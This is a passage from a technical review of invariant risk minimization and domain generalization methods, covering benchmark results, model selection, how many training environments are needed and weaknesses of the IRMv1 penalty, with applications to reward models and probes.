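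Yet one of the 20 IRM settings usually produced a network that got around 65% of the reversed environment right. Only the test data could identify that network. Validation on the training environments missed it because the colour rule scores higher there. Leave-one-out validation did no better. With two training environments, holding one out leaves only one to train on, so the penalty can't compare environments. Colour also predicts the label in the same direction in the held-out environment as in the training one.

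Model selection doesn't seem to have been the whole problem. Even with test-environment validation, IRM was behind plain training on five of the other six datasets and 0.1 points ahead on the sixth. Its small lead in the overall average, 69.2% to 68.9%, comes entirely from Colored MNIST.

The many near-ties with plain training in DomainBed may have occurred because model selection chose settings that made the methods behave much like plain training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods have such settings, for example a penalty of zero. If the penalty lowers accuracy in the training environments, a developer who selects on those environments will tend to choose a weak one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete until it comes with a way to select models.

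### What later benchmarks found

IRM still trails plain training in later comparisons. Yeom and colleagues list DomainBed figures for PACS of 83.5% for IRM, 85.5% for plain training and 86.2% for CORAL. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 81.1% for IRM and 83.8% for plain training, and the gap is six points when the hidden environment is sketches. Fishr, which matches the variance of the training gradients across environments, scores 85.5%. The highest score in that comparison, 87.3%, comes from changing the architecture to a mixture-of-experts network.

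Plain training has become harder to beat. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) describes ERM++, a tuned version of plain training that trains the final classifier for a while before the rest of the network, controls how the rest is fine-tuned, and averages the network's weights. Averaging means that the developer keeps the mean of the weights over many training steps instead of the weights from one step. None of these additions requires knowing which environment an example came from. Averaging may also ease the selection problem, because the final model depends less on which step the developer chooses.

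Napoli and Borin tested ERM++ and eleven other alternatives to plain training on motion data from phones rather than photographs. From three seconds of data, a network has to identify whether a person is walking, running, sitting, standing, or climbing or descending stairs. The environment held out for testing was either a different dataset or a different position of the phone on the body. Covering all combinations of objectives, architectures and pretraining took 410,400 runs.

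No objective on its own was significantly better than plain training in either setting. ERM++ came closest, gaining 0.8 points across datasets. Averaged over all the hyperparameter settings tried, V-REx, which penalizes unequal losses, lowered accuracy across datasets by 7.0 points, CORAL by 2.0 and Group DRO by 1.6. Adding a network component that builds new filters for each input helped more, raising accuracy across datasets by 1.4 points, or by 2.9 when combined with ERM++.

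They also measured how much performance is lost by selecting checkpoints without test data. For each run, they compared the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy in the training environments (ordinary selection) with the checkpoint that did best in the test environment. Among the leading combinations of all three kinds of change, ordinary selection captured 53% of the gain over plain training that the best checkpoints offered across datasets, but only 26% across body positions, or 2.0 points out of a possible 7.6. Some of this gap must be luck, because the best of a hundred checkpoints on a test set will look better than it really is. But the choice of checkpoint reversed the result for one of the four networks, whose runs ended up 1.0 point below plain training under ordinary selection and 2.8 points above it with the best checkpoints.

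Researchers have since studied selection itself. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares selection rules on the same 540 runs, each with 51 checkpoints, so the rules differ only in which checkpoint they choose. The runs include plain training, IRM, V-REx, CORAL and Group DRO.

Specialised methods have done better against plain training on data that combine video, sound, text or other signals. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks, selected them all on the training environments, and concluded that recent methods offer only marginal gains over plain training. The gain was indeed small for sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and plain training 65.6%. But it was more than marginal for diagnosing motor faults, where a method called MOOSA reached 78.2%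 against 69.9% for plain training. On one of the two action-recognition datasets, the best method led by four to six points whichever signals the network received.

However, the best method varied from test to test. MBCD had the highest average on several of the action-recognition tests but the lowest on motor faults, below plain training. Also, MOOSA's main additions are training tasks, reconstructing one signal from another and solving jigsaw puzzles made of several signals, rather than invariance penalties. JAT, the method in the study most similar to DANN, had a higher mean accuracy than plain training in all ten main comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. This is some of the better evidence for an invariance objective under fair selection, although JAT's accuracy was still far below that of training on the test environment, which reached 99.9% on motor faults.

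### Did the networks already know the test environment?

All the DomainBed networks for real images began with ImageNet pretraining, and some researchers think this spoils the comparison. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuning the whole pretrained network on the training environments with freezing it and fitting only the last layer, as one does with a probe. If success in the hidden environment came from what the network learned in the training environments, fine-tuning should do better there.

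On Office-Home, fine-tuning was less accurate than the frozen network, 65.5% to 67.9%. On PACS, fine-tuning was far more accurate when the hidden environment was sketches, 77.1% to 45.9%, but slightly less accurate when it was photographs. The frozen network's advantage was generally larger when the test images looked more like ImageNet. Yu and colleagues conclude that much of the measured generalization to photographs is knowledge from pretraining.

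They recommend pretraining without labels, because the frozen network lost its advantage when it was pretrained that way. With one such method, the frozen network scored 43.4% on Office-Home and the fine-tuned one scored 57.3%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between sketches and photographs, because features learned without labels may be harder for a single linear layer to use even if they carry no less information about the test images.

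This kind of leakage leaves less for an invariance method to contribute, though it doesn't automatically favour plain training over IRM, since both start from the same weights. It can also reward a method for staying close to the pretrained network rather than for comparing environments. Training from scratch would avoid the leakage, but few developers work that way, and PACS and VLCS are too small for it. Larger pretraining sets make the problem worse. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that web-scraped collections cover so many kinds of image that they may already include the supposedly unseen ones.

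Yu and colleagues describe a second way that test data can leak into model selection. A researcher who follows DomainBed's rules can still use test results to narrow the range of hyperparameters beforehand. As a remedy, they propose using the same hyperparameters for several test environments. When they selected on test data for three environments jointly instead of separately, the unfair advantage shrank by 35% to 79%. The advantage was at most 1.3 points with separate selection, so this leak is too small to overturn DomainBed's result but large enough to produce the small gains that many papers report.

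### Where group labels helped

Methods that use extra labels have clearly beaten plain training in some cases, and the type of label matters. Group DRO's large gains on waterbirds and celebrity faces, described in the previous section, came from labels that record the shortcut in each example, not just the example's environment.

In a harder version of those tests, Kim and colleagues removed the smallest of the four groups from the training data and tested on that group alone. Every method could use a few labelled test examples for tuning, so model selection was not the obstacle.

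| Method | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| DANN | 35.8 | 23.5 | 0.9 |
| Group DRO | 61.4 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
| Group DRO, with labelled examples of the missing group | 90.6 | 89.3 | 73.1 |

DANN did much worse than plain training on the birds and faces, although it had seen unlabelled images from the missing group. Group DRO gained 13 points on the birds and 27.5 on the faces. On Colored MNIST, Group DRO was only slightly better than plain training until it received labelled examples of the missing group, and then it nearly matched the best possible colour-blind predictor. So the group labels helped to the extent that the training data included examples that contradict the shortcut.

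Methods that use only environment labels have also beaten plain training, but under narrower conditions. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to hospital data. Invariance methods were significantly better than plain training only when the shortcut was so strong that plain training relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it reversed. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut. The paper also shows that a high test score can be misleading. A model trained in the reversed environment scored very highly there, but only because it had learned the reversed shortcut, and it would have failed anywhere else.

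### The objection that the benchmarks had no harmful shortcuts

In every case where these methods outperformed plain training, the data had a shortcut that clearly hurts at test time, and most of DomainBed may have no such shortcut. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in detail. "Accuracy on the line" means that when researchers plot many models by their accuracy on new data from the training environments and their accuracy in the test environment, the points lie close to a rising line. Many benchmarks show this pattern, so the best model in the training environments is also the best in the test environment. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that a benchmark which can reliably reveal dependence on spurious features should not show a strong rising line.

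The numbers from Colored MNIST make the reason visible. Suppose that a classifier follows colour on a fraction q of the images and follows shape perfectly on the rest. In the two training environments together, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%, so training accuracy in per cent is

85q + 75(1 − q) = 75 + 10q.

If colour is right c% of the time in the test environment, test accuracy is

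cq + 75(1 − q) = 75 + (c − 75)q.

In the original task c is 10, and every point that a model gains in training by using colour lowers its test accuracy by 6.5 points. If c were 80, colour would still be spurious in the sense used here, because its relation to the label would still change, but test accuracy would be 75 + 5q. A model that used colour would do better in both training and the test, and an invariance method that removed colour could only lower accuracy. Invariance can improve test accuracy only if the shortcut becomes less reliable than the features that would replace it. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a forerunner of the 2025 paper, states the general condition that the spurious correlation has to reverse or weaken sufficiently in the test environment.

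Few of the popular datasets seem to meet it. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, another widely used suite for shifts between training and deployment, and found accuracy on the line in many of them. *Spawrious* (2023) had already made a similar criticism. It treats Colored MNIST as the exception in DomainBed, and notes that the satellite-image task in WILDS tests on pictures taken several years later, which makes it harder without reversing any shortcut. Photographs and sketches of a dog look very different, but the change doesn't turn a feature that indicated "dog" into one that indicates "horse".

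The averages may also hide harmful shortcuts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets in which models that were more accurate in training did worse. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test examples. Such a search will usually find a few examples by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the subsets were large and the examples in each were related.

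Label noise also affects the pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) varied the amount of noise in a version of Colored MNIST. With little noise, accuracy in and out of distribution rose together, but with more noise, one rose as the other fell. This reversal occurred only when the networks had fitted the noisy labels completely. When training stopped early, the two accuracies rose together again. This matters for reward models because people often disagree about which response is better.

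Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the old benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) finds that even among datasets built to contain shortcuts, a method that ranks at the top on one can do poorly on another. It suggests that developers choose the benchmark in which the shortcut makes the task about as difficult as it does in their own data.

Invariance methods failed to beat plain training on photographs and sketches, but this is poor evidence that they cannot remove a harmful shortcut, because the shortcuts in those images probably did little harm. An ordinary held-out set of preference comparisons is likely to be a poor test of the scores used in alignment for the same reason. If annotators favour long responses in the training set, they probably favour them in the held-out set too, so a reward model that uses length will look better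 on both.

But these methods only partly solve the problem. On Colored MNIST, where the shortcut is certainly harmful, IRM with a realistic selection method scored 10.1%. The gains were also limited on hospital data with planted shortcuts. The penalties can also hurt performance when there is no harmful shortcut to fix, and IRM lost 5.5 points on DomainNet.

The objection also makes the selection problem worse. In the colour example, the invariant model is best when c is below 75, but validation on the training environments ranks it last. When c is above 75, that validation ranks the models correctly, but the best model uses the shortcut.

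A developer with unlabelled examples from the new environment can find out which case is more likely. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer, first on familiar data and then on the new data. If these agreement rates fall on a line across many pairs, the models' accuracies tend to fall on the same line, and the developer can keep the model that scores best on familiar data. If the rates don't fall on a line, the check doesn't show which model to keep.

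## Training environments that are too few or too alike

The third premise is that the training environments vary enough to expose the spurious features. In principle, two environments are enough in Colored MNIST, because only colour changes its relation to the label. Chatbot responses differ in length, layout, tone and many other features, and any of these may predict the label better in one dataset than in another. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments IRM needs when several features change at once.

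### Counting environments

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with a fixed probability, and the features then follow Gaussian distributions that depend on the label:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²I), z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²I), x = f(z_c, z_e).

The invariant features z_c have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the mean and variance of the changing features z_e depend on the environment e. The developer sees only x, which mixes the two kinds of feature without losing information about either. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from every environment, so no failure can be due to small samples.

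IRM minimizes training loss subject to the constraint that one classifier is optimal in all environments. Let E be the number of training environments and d the number of changing features, and suppose f is linear. If E > d, every useful linear solution that meets the constraint ignores the changing features, except in rare coincidences of the means and variances. If E ≤ d and the means are linearly independent, some solution meets the constraint, uses changing features and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so IRM ranks it above that predictor.

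A small example with three changing features and two environments shows how this happens. All features have variance 1, the two labels are equally common, and there is one invariant feature with mean 1 for positive items and −1 for negative ones. The changing features have these means for positive items, and the opposite means for negative ones:

| Environment | z1 | z2 | z3 | z1 + z2 + z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
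| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Each changing feature is related to the label differently in A and B, but their sum is related to it in exactly the same way in both, so IRM does not rule out the sum. The invariant feature alone gives the right answer 84% of the time, the sum alone 96%, and all four features added together 98%. IRM selects the predictor that adds all four, and so does plain training on equal amounts of data from A and B. If a new environment reverses the signs of the three changing features, this predictor is right 16% of the time.

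A combination of features looks stable only if it is as strongly related to the label in every other environment as it is in A, so each environment after the first adds one equation. With three weights, one equation leaves a plane of combinations that look stable. A third environment with means (1, 0, 1) rules out the sum but leaves z1 + 2·z3, which has mean 3 in all three environments and predicts the label correctly 91% of the time on its own. A fourth environment with means (1, 1, 0) rules that out too, and no combination remains.

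In the example, predictors that use only changing features beat the invariant predictor in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this happens whenever some stable combination of changing features separates the labels more clearly, relative to its noise, than the invariant features do. This is more likely when there are far fewer environments than changing features.

They also ran a simulation with six changing features, which allowed almost 100% accuracy, while the invariant features allowed 71.9%. With up to six environments, IRM usually did about as well as plain training and failed just as badly when the correlations reversed. With seven or more, it came close to the invariant predictor. But training was unstable, and IRM often learned the same solution as plain training unless they tuned the penalty and learning rate carefully.

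### Far from the training data

The result for nonlinear f is more pessimistic. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features in the regions around the clusters of training data. Everywhere else, it uses all the features, as plain training does. These regions can be drawn to leave out very little training data, about four examples in a million when there are 100 changing features, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. But nearly all the data from a sufficiently different environment falls outside them, where the predictor uses all the features. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 95% of the time.

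The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. Colored MNIST can't test whether it would, because only the proportions change at test time and no test image is far from the training data. Still, the proof means that a near-perfect value of the IRMv1 objective guarantees little about a predictor's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Similar results hold for several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on the variance of the losses.

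### Variety and sample size

Counting treats two almost identical environments as two, which makes sense only with unlimited data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how different the environments are with a separation parameter γ:

γ² = E[max_j Δ_j(X_inv)²], where Δ_j(x) = max_e E_e[X_j | X_inv = x] − min_e E_e[X_j | X_inv = x].

X_inv stands for the invariant features and X_j for one spurious feature. Δ_j is the largest gap between any two environments in the average of X_j, among items with the same invariant features. γ summarises the widest of these gaps.

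In the linear model that Zhou and colleagues analyse, the label affects the spurious features, and the strength of this effect may vary between environments. If it doesn't vary (γ = 0), all the environments have the same distribution, and no amount of data is enough to identify the invariant features. This happens in the background section's example where colour disagrees with the label equally often in both training environments.

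If γ is above 0 and the environments differ in every spurious direction, the squared error of the best estimate is at most proportional to

k(D − k)/(N·γ²),

where D is the total number of features, k the number of invariant dimensions and N the total number of examples. When N is well below k(D − k)/γ², no estimator is reliable. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data needed. If the same scaling held for Colored MNIST, changing the colour error rates from 10% and 20% to 14% and 16% would make the gap a fifth as large and require about 25 times as many images.

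The formula requires every spurious direction to vary by an amount comparable to γ. A large γ doesn't guarantee this, because it can come from a single feature. In the example with three changing features, z1 behaves very differently in A and B, but the sum of the three features remains hidden. Meeting the requirement takes at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, which agrees with the count of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

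Fewer environments can be enough when the problem has a simpler structure. Zhou and colleagues simulated 20 separate features, 4 of them invariant, with only four environments. The algorithm had to choose which features to keep rather than consider every weighted combination of them. At a γ of 0.1, it found 20% of the invariant features, no better than a random choice. At 0.6, it found all of them. In a separate comparison, increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised the share it found from 70% to 100%.

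Variety also helps plain training. On a version of Colored MNIST, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased worst-case accuracy from 61% to 84% for IRM and from 54% to 76% for plain training. IRM was already ahead at γ = 0, where its penalty has nothing to compare, so part of its lead probably has another cause. On the celebrity faces and waterbirds, the more varied setting removed the shared bias from the data, and IRM's lead in the worst group fell from six points to one or two. In these experiments, more varied data generally improved accuracy more than the penalty did.

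Even varied and plentiful data may not be enough for a fast algorithm to find what is invariant. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets with only two clearly different environments, in which the one invariant direction combines a few of a great many variables. Checking every candidate direction would find it from a moderate number of examples, but would take exponentially long. Any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a search problem that they assume to be hard. They don't derive this assumption from the standard conjectures about hard problems, and they describe the result as a worst case. The result is a reason not to conclude from IRM's failure that the data lacked the necessary information, but it isn't evidence that preference data or activations have this structure.

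### When more environments help

Extra environments can't help IRM beat plain training if both methods are heading for the same answer. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, show that this is so under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the expected label for any given input does not. Suppose the developer chooses from a finite set H of predictors that includes the right one. To come within ν of the lowest possible loss with probability 1 − δ, plain training needs about

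(8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ)

examples, where L is a bound on the loss. IRM needs the same number with 4 in place of 2, plus a separate minimum that doesn't depend on the size of H. For a million predictors and δ = 0.05, the change from 2 to 4 adds 4%.

If the spurious feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it, plain training stays biased even with infinite data, while IRM can approach the right predictor. But in the polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues study, the number of environments IRM needs grows as n^p for n input features and a polynomial of degree p. With ten inputs and degree two, that is on the order of a hundred environments.

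They tested this by comparing IRM with plain training on new versions of Colored MNIST. Under covariate shift, neither method was clearly better. On the original task, IRM again did much better. When a hidden cause linked colour to the errors in the labels, IRM's error rate was 45%, only slightly better than guessing, and plain training's was 70%.

The required number of environments also depends on where the new ones come from. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that the training environments are a random sample from the same family as future environments, and they seek a rule with an error rate of at most τ in nearly all future environments. The number of training environments needed depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of environments that the available rules can "shatter". The rules shatter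 a set if, for every way of dividing it in two, some rule has an error below τ − α in every environment in one part and above τ in every environment in the other, where α is a chosen margin.

Suppose the longer response usually wins in one preference dataset and the shorter one usually wins in another. A rule that rewards length does well only in the first dataset, and a rule that rewards brevity does well only in the second. A rule that rewards correctness might do well in both, and one that rewards mistakes might do well in neither. These four rules shatter the two datasets, so the dimension is at least two.

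If some available rule has a low enough error in every environment, a developer can pick the rule with the smallest worst-case error over E training environments. For dimension s, with probability 1 − δ, the share of new environments in which this rule's error exceeds a threshold τ is then at most of order (s·log²E + log(1/δ))/E. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general. Plain training can fail here because it minimizes average error. It selects a rule with no errors in half the environments and 50% error in the rest (25% on average) over a rule with 30% error in every environment.

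If all the environments are similar, the dimension is one and a single environment can be enough. Dwork and colleagues test on environments drawn from the same family as the training environments, so when these are similar, the test is easy too. This doesn't conflict with Zhou and colleagues, for whom similar environments are the problem, because IRM is meant to handle environments unlike any in training. A monitor that serves a stable group of users may be close to the setting of Dwork and colleagues. A reward model used to train a policy probably isn't, because training changes the responses it has to score.

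A developer can't confirm from a few training environments that they are varied enough. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the conditions that would guarantee success, one of which is that every combination of causal and spurious factors occurs in some training environment. For a reward model, this would mean correct and incorrect answers of every length, in every format and tone. Developers can't check this for factors they haven't thought of.

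### Environments inferred from the data

Many datasets don't record which environment an example came from. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose EIIL, which infers environments from the pooled data. It first trains a reference model in the standard way. It then holds that model fixed and divides the examples into two groups so as to maximize the model's IRMv1 penalty. It then trains a new model on the two groups with IRM or Group DRO. If the reference model relies on colour, the split puts examples where colour agrees with the label in one group and those where it disagrees in the other. These groups differ more in how colour relates to the label than the original Colored MNIST environments do.

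EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy on the reversed test environment of Colored MNIST, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments. On the waterbirds dataset, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while Group DRO with true group labels reached 84.6%. EIIL worked better there when Creager and colleagues stopped training the reference model early, perhaps because networks learn easy features such as the background first. In detecting toxic comments, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, close to the 69.8% of Group DRO with group labels. But Creager and colleagues tuned every method on that task using group labels in the validation data, so EIIL still depended on some knowledge of the groups.

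EIIL assumes that the reference model has learned the wrong feature. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the labels in Colored MNIST instead of 25%, shape became more predictive than colour. The reference model learned shape, so EIIL treated shape as the shortcut, and the final model failed on a task that plain training handled well.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no method can avoid this problem using only the pooled inputs and labels. For example, the pooled training data of Colored MNIST could have come from two different sets of environments. In the true set, shape is invariant and colour varies. In the other, colour is invariant and agrees with the label 85% of the time, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Both sets produce the same pooled data, in which both features agree with the label in 63.75% of examples.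 Lin and colleagues extend the argument to pooled data in general, so a method that infers environments needs a further assumption about which feature is spurious.

They then built the second dataset and compared the methods on both. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Given environments? | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
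| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Only IRM, which received the environment labels, did reasonably well on both. These labels contain information that the inputs and the target labels lack.

Lin and colleagues propose forming the environments from other recorded information, such as the time or place of a photograph. This information must meet two conditions. First, it must not help predict the label once the invariant features are known, which rules out anything that directly causes the label or results from it. Second, for every spurious feature, there must be a way to split the data using this information so that the feature's relation to the label differs between environments.

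Both conditions mattered in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. In a smile-detection task where gender was the spurious feature, plain training gave a worst-case accuracy of 47.6%. Forming environments from one other recorded attribute barely changed this, but using seven raised it to 67.3%. In a task of classifying land cover in Africa from satellite data, accuracy was 66.1% with environments based on location and 62.5% with environments based on climate. Lin and colleagues say climate did worse because it helps to predict land cover, which breaks the first condition.

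### What could count as an environment for preferences and activations

Preference data may record which model wrote each response, the prompt and its topic, and who chose between the responses. Any of these could be used to divide the data into training environments, and we can use the two conditions to judge each option.

Source models look like the best choice of training environments for a reward model. If annotators don't know which model wrote a response, the model's identity can affect their choice only through the text. If one model's longer responses tend to be its better ones and another's tend to be padded, splitting the data by source model shows that length doesn't reliably predict quality. The split won't help if all the models have learned the same long, bulleted style.

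Style also varies across prompts and topics, but what makes a response good can vary too. A step-by-step derivation improves an answer to a mathematics question but spoils a short poem. An invariance penalty across those topics could remove features that the score should depend on. Topics may work better as environments for a probe that detects harmful requests, if the same definition of harm applies to all of them.

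Annotators break the first condition because their skill and taste directly affect the label. If experts choose the correct response in 90% of pairs and hurried workers in 65%, the relation between correctness and the label differs between the two groups, and IRM would penalise the reward model for using correctness.

But a split by annotator may be the only one of these that can expose a real preference among annotators for longer responses. Lin and colleagues treat the direct causes of the label as the invariant features, and length may be one of them. If so, its effect will be much the same across topics and source models as long as similar people do the labelling. This is covariate shift, so IRM and plain training would learn the same score, which would reward length. Using annotators with different tastes or instructions would make the effect vary, but they might also differ in how well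 they notice mistakes.

A probe's training activations normally have to come from one model, because the coordinates of separately trained models don't correspond. The environments could still differ in dataset, language or which model wrote the text. Datasets that define harm or deception differently would cause the same problem as annotators with different standards.

The linear count is especially worrying for probes, because a linear probe can use any weighted combination of directions in the activations. If presentation affects a hundred directions independently, a developer would need at least 101 environments that differ in the right ways. Few collections of existing datasets are likely to have that much variation, which is one reason to create it by rewriting items.

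## Penalties that do not enforce the invariance they name

The fourth premise can fail even when the training environments vary in the right ways, because the penalty may not enforce the invariance that the objective names. The ideal IRM objective compares a classifier with every other classifier on the same features. IRMv1 only checks whether scaling the model's outputs up or down would lower the loss in some environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) presents a very small problem in which this weaker check leads to more reliance on colour than plain training does.

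### The two-bit example

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two binary inputs. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 stands for the digit's shape and has the opposite sign to Y with probability α. X2 stands for its colour and has the opposite sign to Y with probability β. Only β changes between environments. Each environment is written as a pair (α, β), and the original training environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2).

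In the example where IRM fails, the training environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), and the test environment is (0.1, 0.9). Shape is now the better predictor in training, which should make the problem easier. Kamath and colleagues compare plain training, ideal IRM and a scalar version of IRM. The scalar version picks the predictor with the lowest training loss among those whose IRMv1 derivative is exactly zero in every training environment. IRMv1 approaches this version as λ grows. The loss is half the squared error, and the data are unlimited.

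| | Plain training | Ideal IRM | Scalar IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when shape and colour are both +1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Output when shape is +1 and colour is −1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss in (0.1, 0.2) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss in (0.1, 0.25) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss in the test environment (0.1, 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

(The paper prints 0.28 for plain training in the test environment, but the outputs it lists give 0.30. The ranking is the same.)

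Ideal IRM has slightly higher training loss than plain training, but its performance does not drop when colour reverses in the test. Scalar IRM also has slightly higher training loss, and it does worse than plain training in the test. Although its constraint was supposed to remove colour, it increases the weight on colour from 0.25 under plain training to 0.33 and reduces the weight on shape from 0.69 to 0.63.

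Accuracy would not reveal this. All three predictors weight shape more than colour, so their outputs always agree in sign and each is right 90% of the time in every environment.

### What the derivative misses

Scalar IRM's predictor clearly violates the ideal condition, a stable expected label for each output:

| Output | Average label in (0.1, 0.2) | Average label in (0.1, 0.25) | Average label in (0.1, 0.9) |
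|---|---|---|---|
| 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.976 |

In both training environments, the high outputs are a little too high and the low ones too low. Scaling all outputs down would reduce the first error and increase the second. These effects cancel exactly, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the scale is zero.

This is not a coincidence of the chosen numbers. Write the predictor as w1·X1 + w2·X2, and let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β be the correlations of shape and colour with the label. The derivative is zero when

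w1² + w2² + 2·w1·w2·a·b = w1·a + w2·b.

For this to hold at two different values of b, the terms containing b must cancel, so 2·w1·w2·a = w2. One solution is w2 = 0, which ignores colour. The other is w1 = 1/(2a), which gives w2 = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)). This second solution does not depend on b, so it satisfies the constraint in every environment with the same α, and adding more such environments can't rule it out. Scalar IRM selects it over the ideal solution whenever colour's average error rate in training is below about 29%.

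The expression under the root is positive only if a² is above 1/2, so shape must disagree with the label in fewer than 14.6% of cases (or more than 85.4%). The original Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, so the extra solutions don't exist there and the scalar version agrees with ideal IRM. IRM's best-known success therefore comes from a task where this failure cannot occur. With the logistic loss, which reward models use, the failure appears when label noise is below about 7.7%, so cleanly labelled data are more prone to it than noisy data.

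Raising λ doesn't help either. As λ grows from zero, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the plain predictor to the scalar one, and its weight on colour rises.

The problem was milder in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method on images built to match the failing example. IRMv1 did about as well as plain training, although in theory it should do worse. For both methods, the network with the lowest training objective had a test loss close to that of always predicting zero. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately, as the two-bit model does, and generally less clear with the logistic loss.

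Ideal IRM can also select a poor predictor when several are invariant. In another example from the paper, two inputs predict the label equally well when they are not zero, but how often the second is zero varies by environment. If it is rarely zero in training, IRM selects the predictor that uses it. In the worst new environment, that input is almost always zero, and the predictor does no better than a constant, which has a loss of 0.5. A predictor using the first input would have had a loss of 0.47 in every environment.

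### Small samples

The calculations so far use exact probabilities. In a finite sample, even a truly invariant feature has a slightly different relation to the label in each environment.

Kamath and colleagues imitate this with three environments in which α should be 0.25 but is 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, with similarly small errors in β. The best weights on shape alone are then 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498. No single weight is optimal in all three, and the only predictor that satisfies the scalar constraint exactly is the one that always outputs zero.

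When λ was small, IRMv1's soft penalty tolerated such errors, and the method learned nearly the same predictor from the perturbed environments as from the exact ones. When λ became large enough, the predictor from the perturbed environments dropped abruptly to zero. Developers can therefore raise λ safely only if they also collect more data.

### Networks that fit their training data

The opposite problem occurs when a network is flexible enough to fit every training label. For squared error, the IRMv1 derivative in an environment is proportional to the average of

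(Φ(X) − Y)·Φ(X).

If the output equals the label on every training example, the first factor is always zero, and so is the penalty, whichever features the network used. On Colored MNIST, a network could predict the label from colour on most images and memorise the 15% where colour and label disagree. Its training loss and penalty would both be zero, but its accuracy on new images from the reversed environment would be about 10%.

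The logistic loss has the same weakness. If every training example is on the correct side by a margin m, the derivative has size m/(1 + e^m). This is 0.27 for a margin of 1 but only 0.0005 for a margin of 10, and the penalty squares it. V-REx is also vulnerable, because losses that are all close to zero have almost no variance. Group DRO had the same difficulty on the bird and face photographs.

In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence that network size affects how well IRM methods work. They varied the width of the hidden layers in networks trained on Colored MNIST. Accuracy fell for nearly all the IRM methods they studied when the layers were wider than the usual 390 units. Two of the three methods that held up best at 800 units or more, a Bayesian method and one that encourages sparse networks, had been designed for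 large models. Overfitting would explain this pattern, but the experiment varied only width, so it can't exclude other causes.

An invariance penalty can also fail to enforce invariance in a linear probe, even though the probe is a small model. A probe may have several thousand activations as inputs and only a few hundred labelled examples. Unless the examples are linearly dependent, some set of weights then fits every label exactly, and an invariance penalty computed on those examples is zero. The same problem arises in reward models if training continues until they rank nearly every training pair correctly by a wide margin.

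### The loss and the penalty pull in different directions

Even with unlimited data and no overfitting, using a spurious feature lowers the training loss, and near the invariant predictor this reduction can easily outweigh the penalty.

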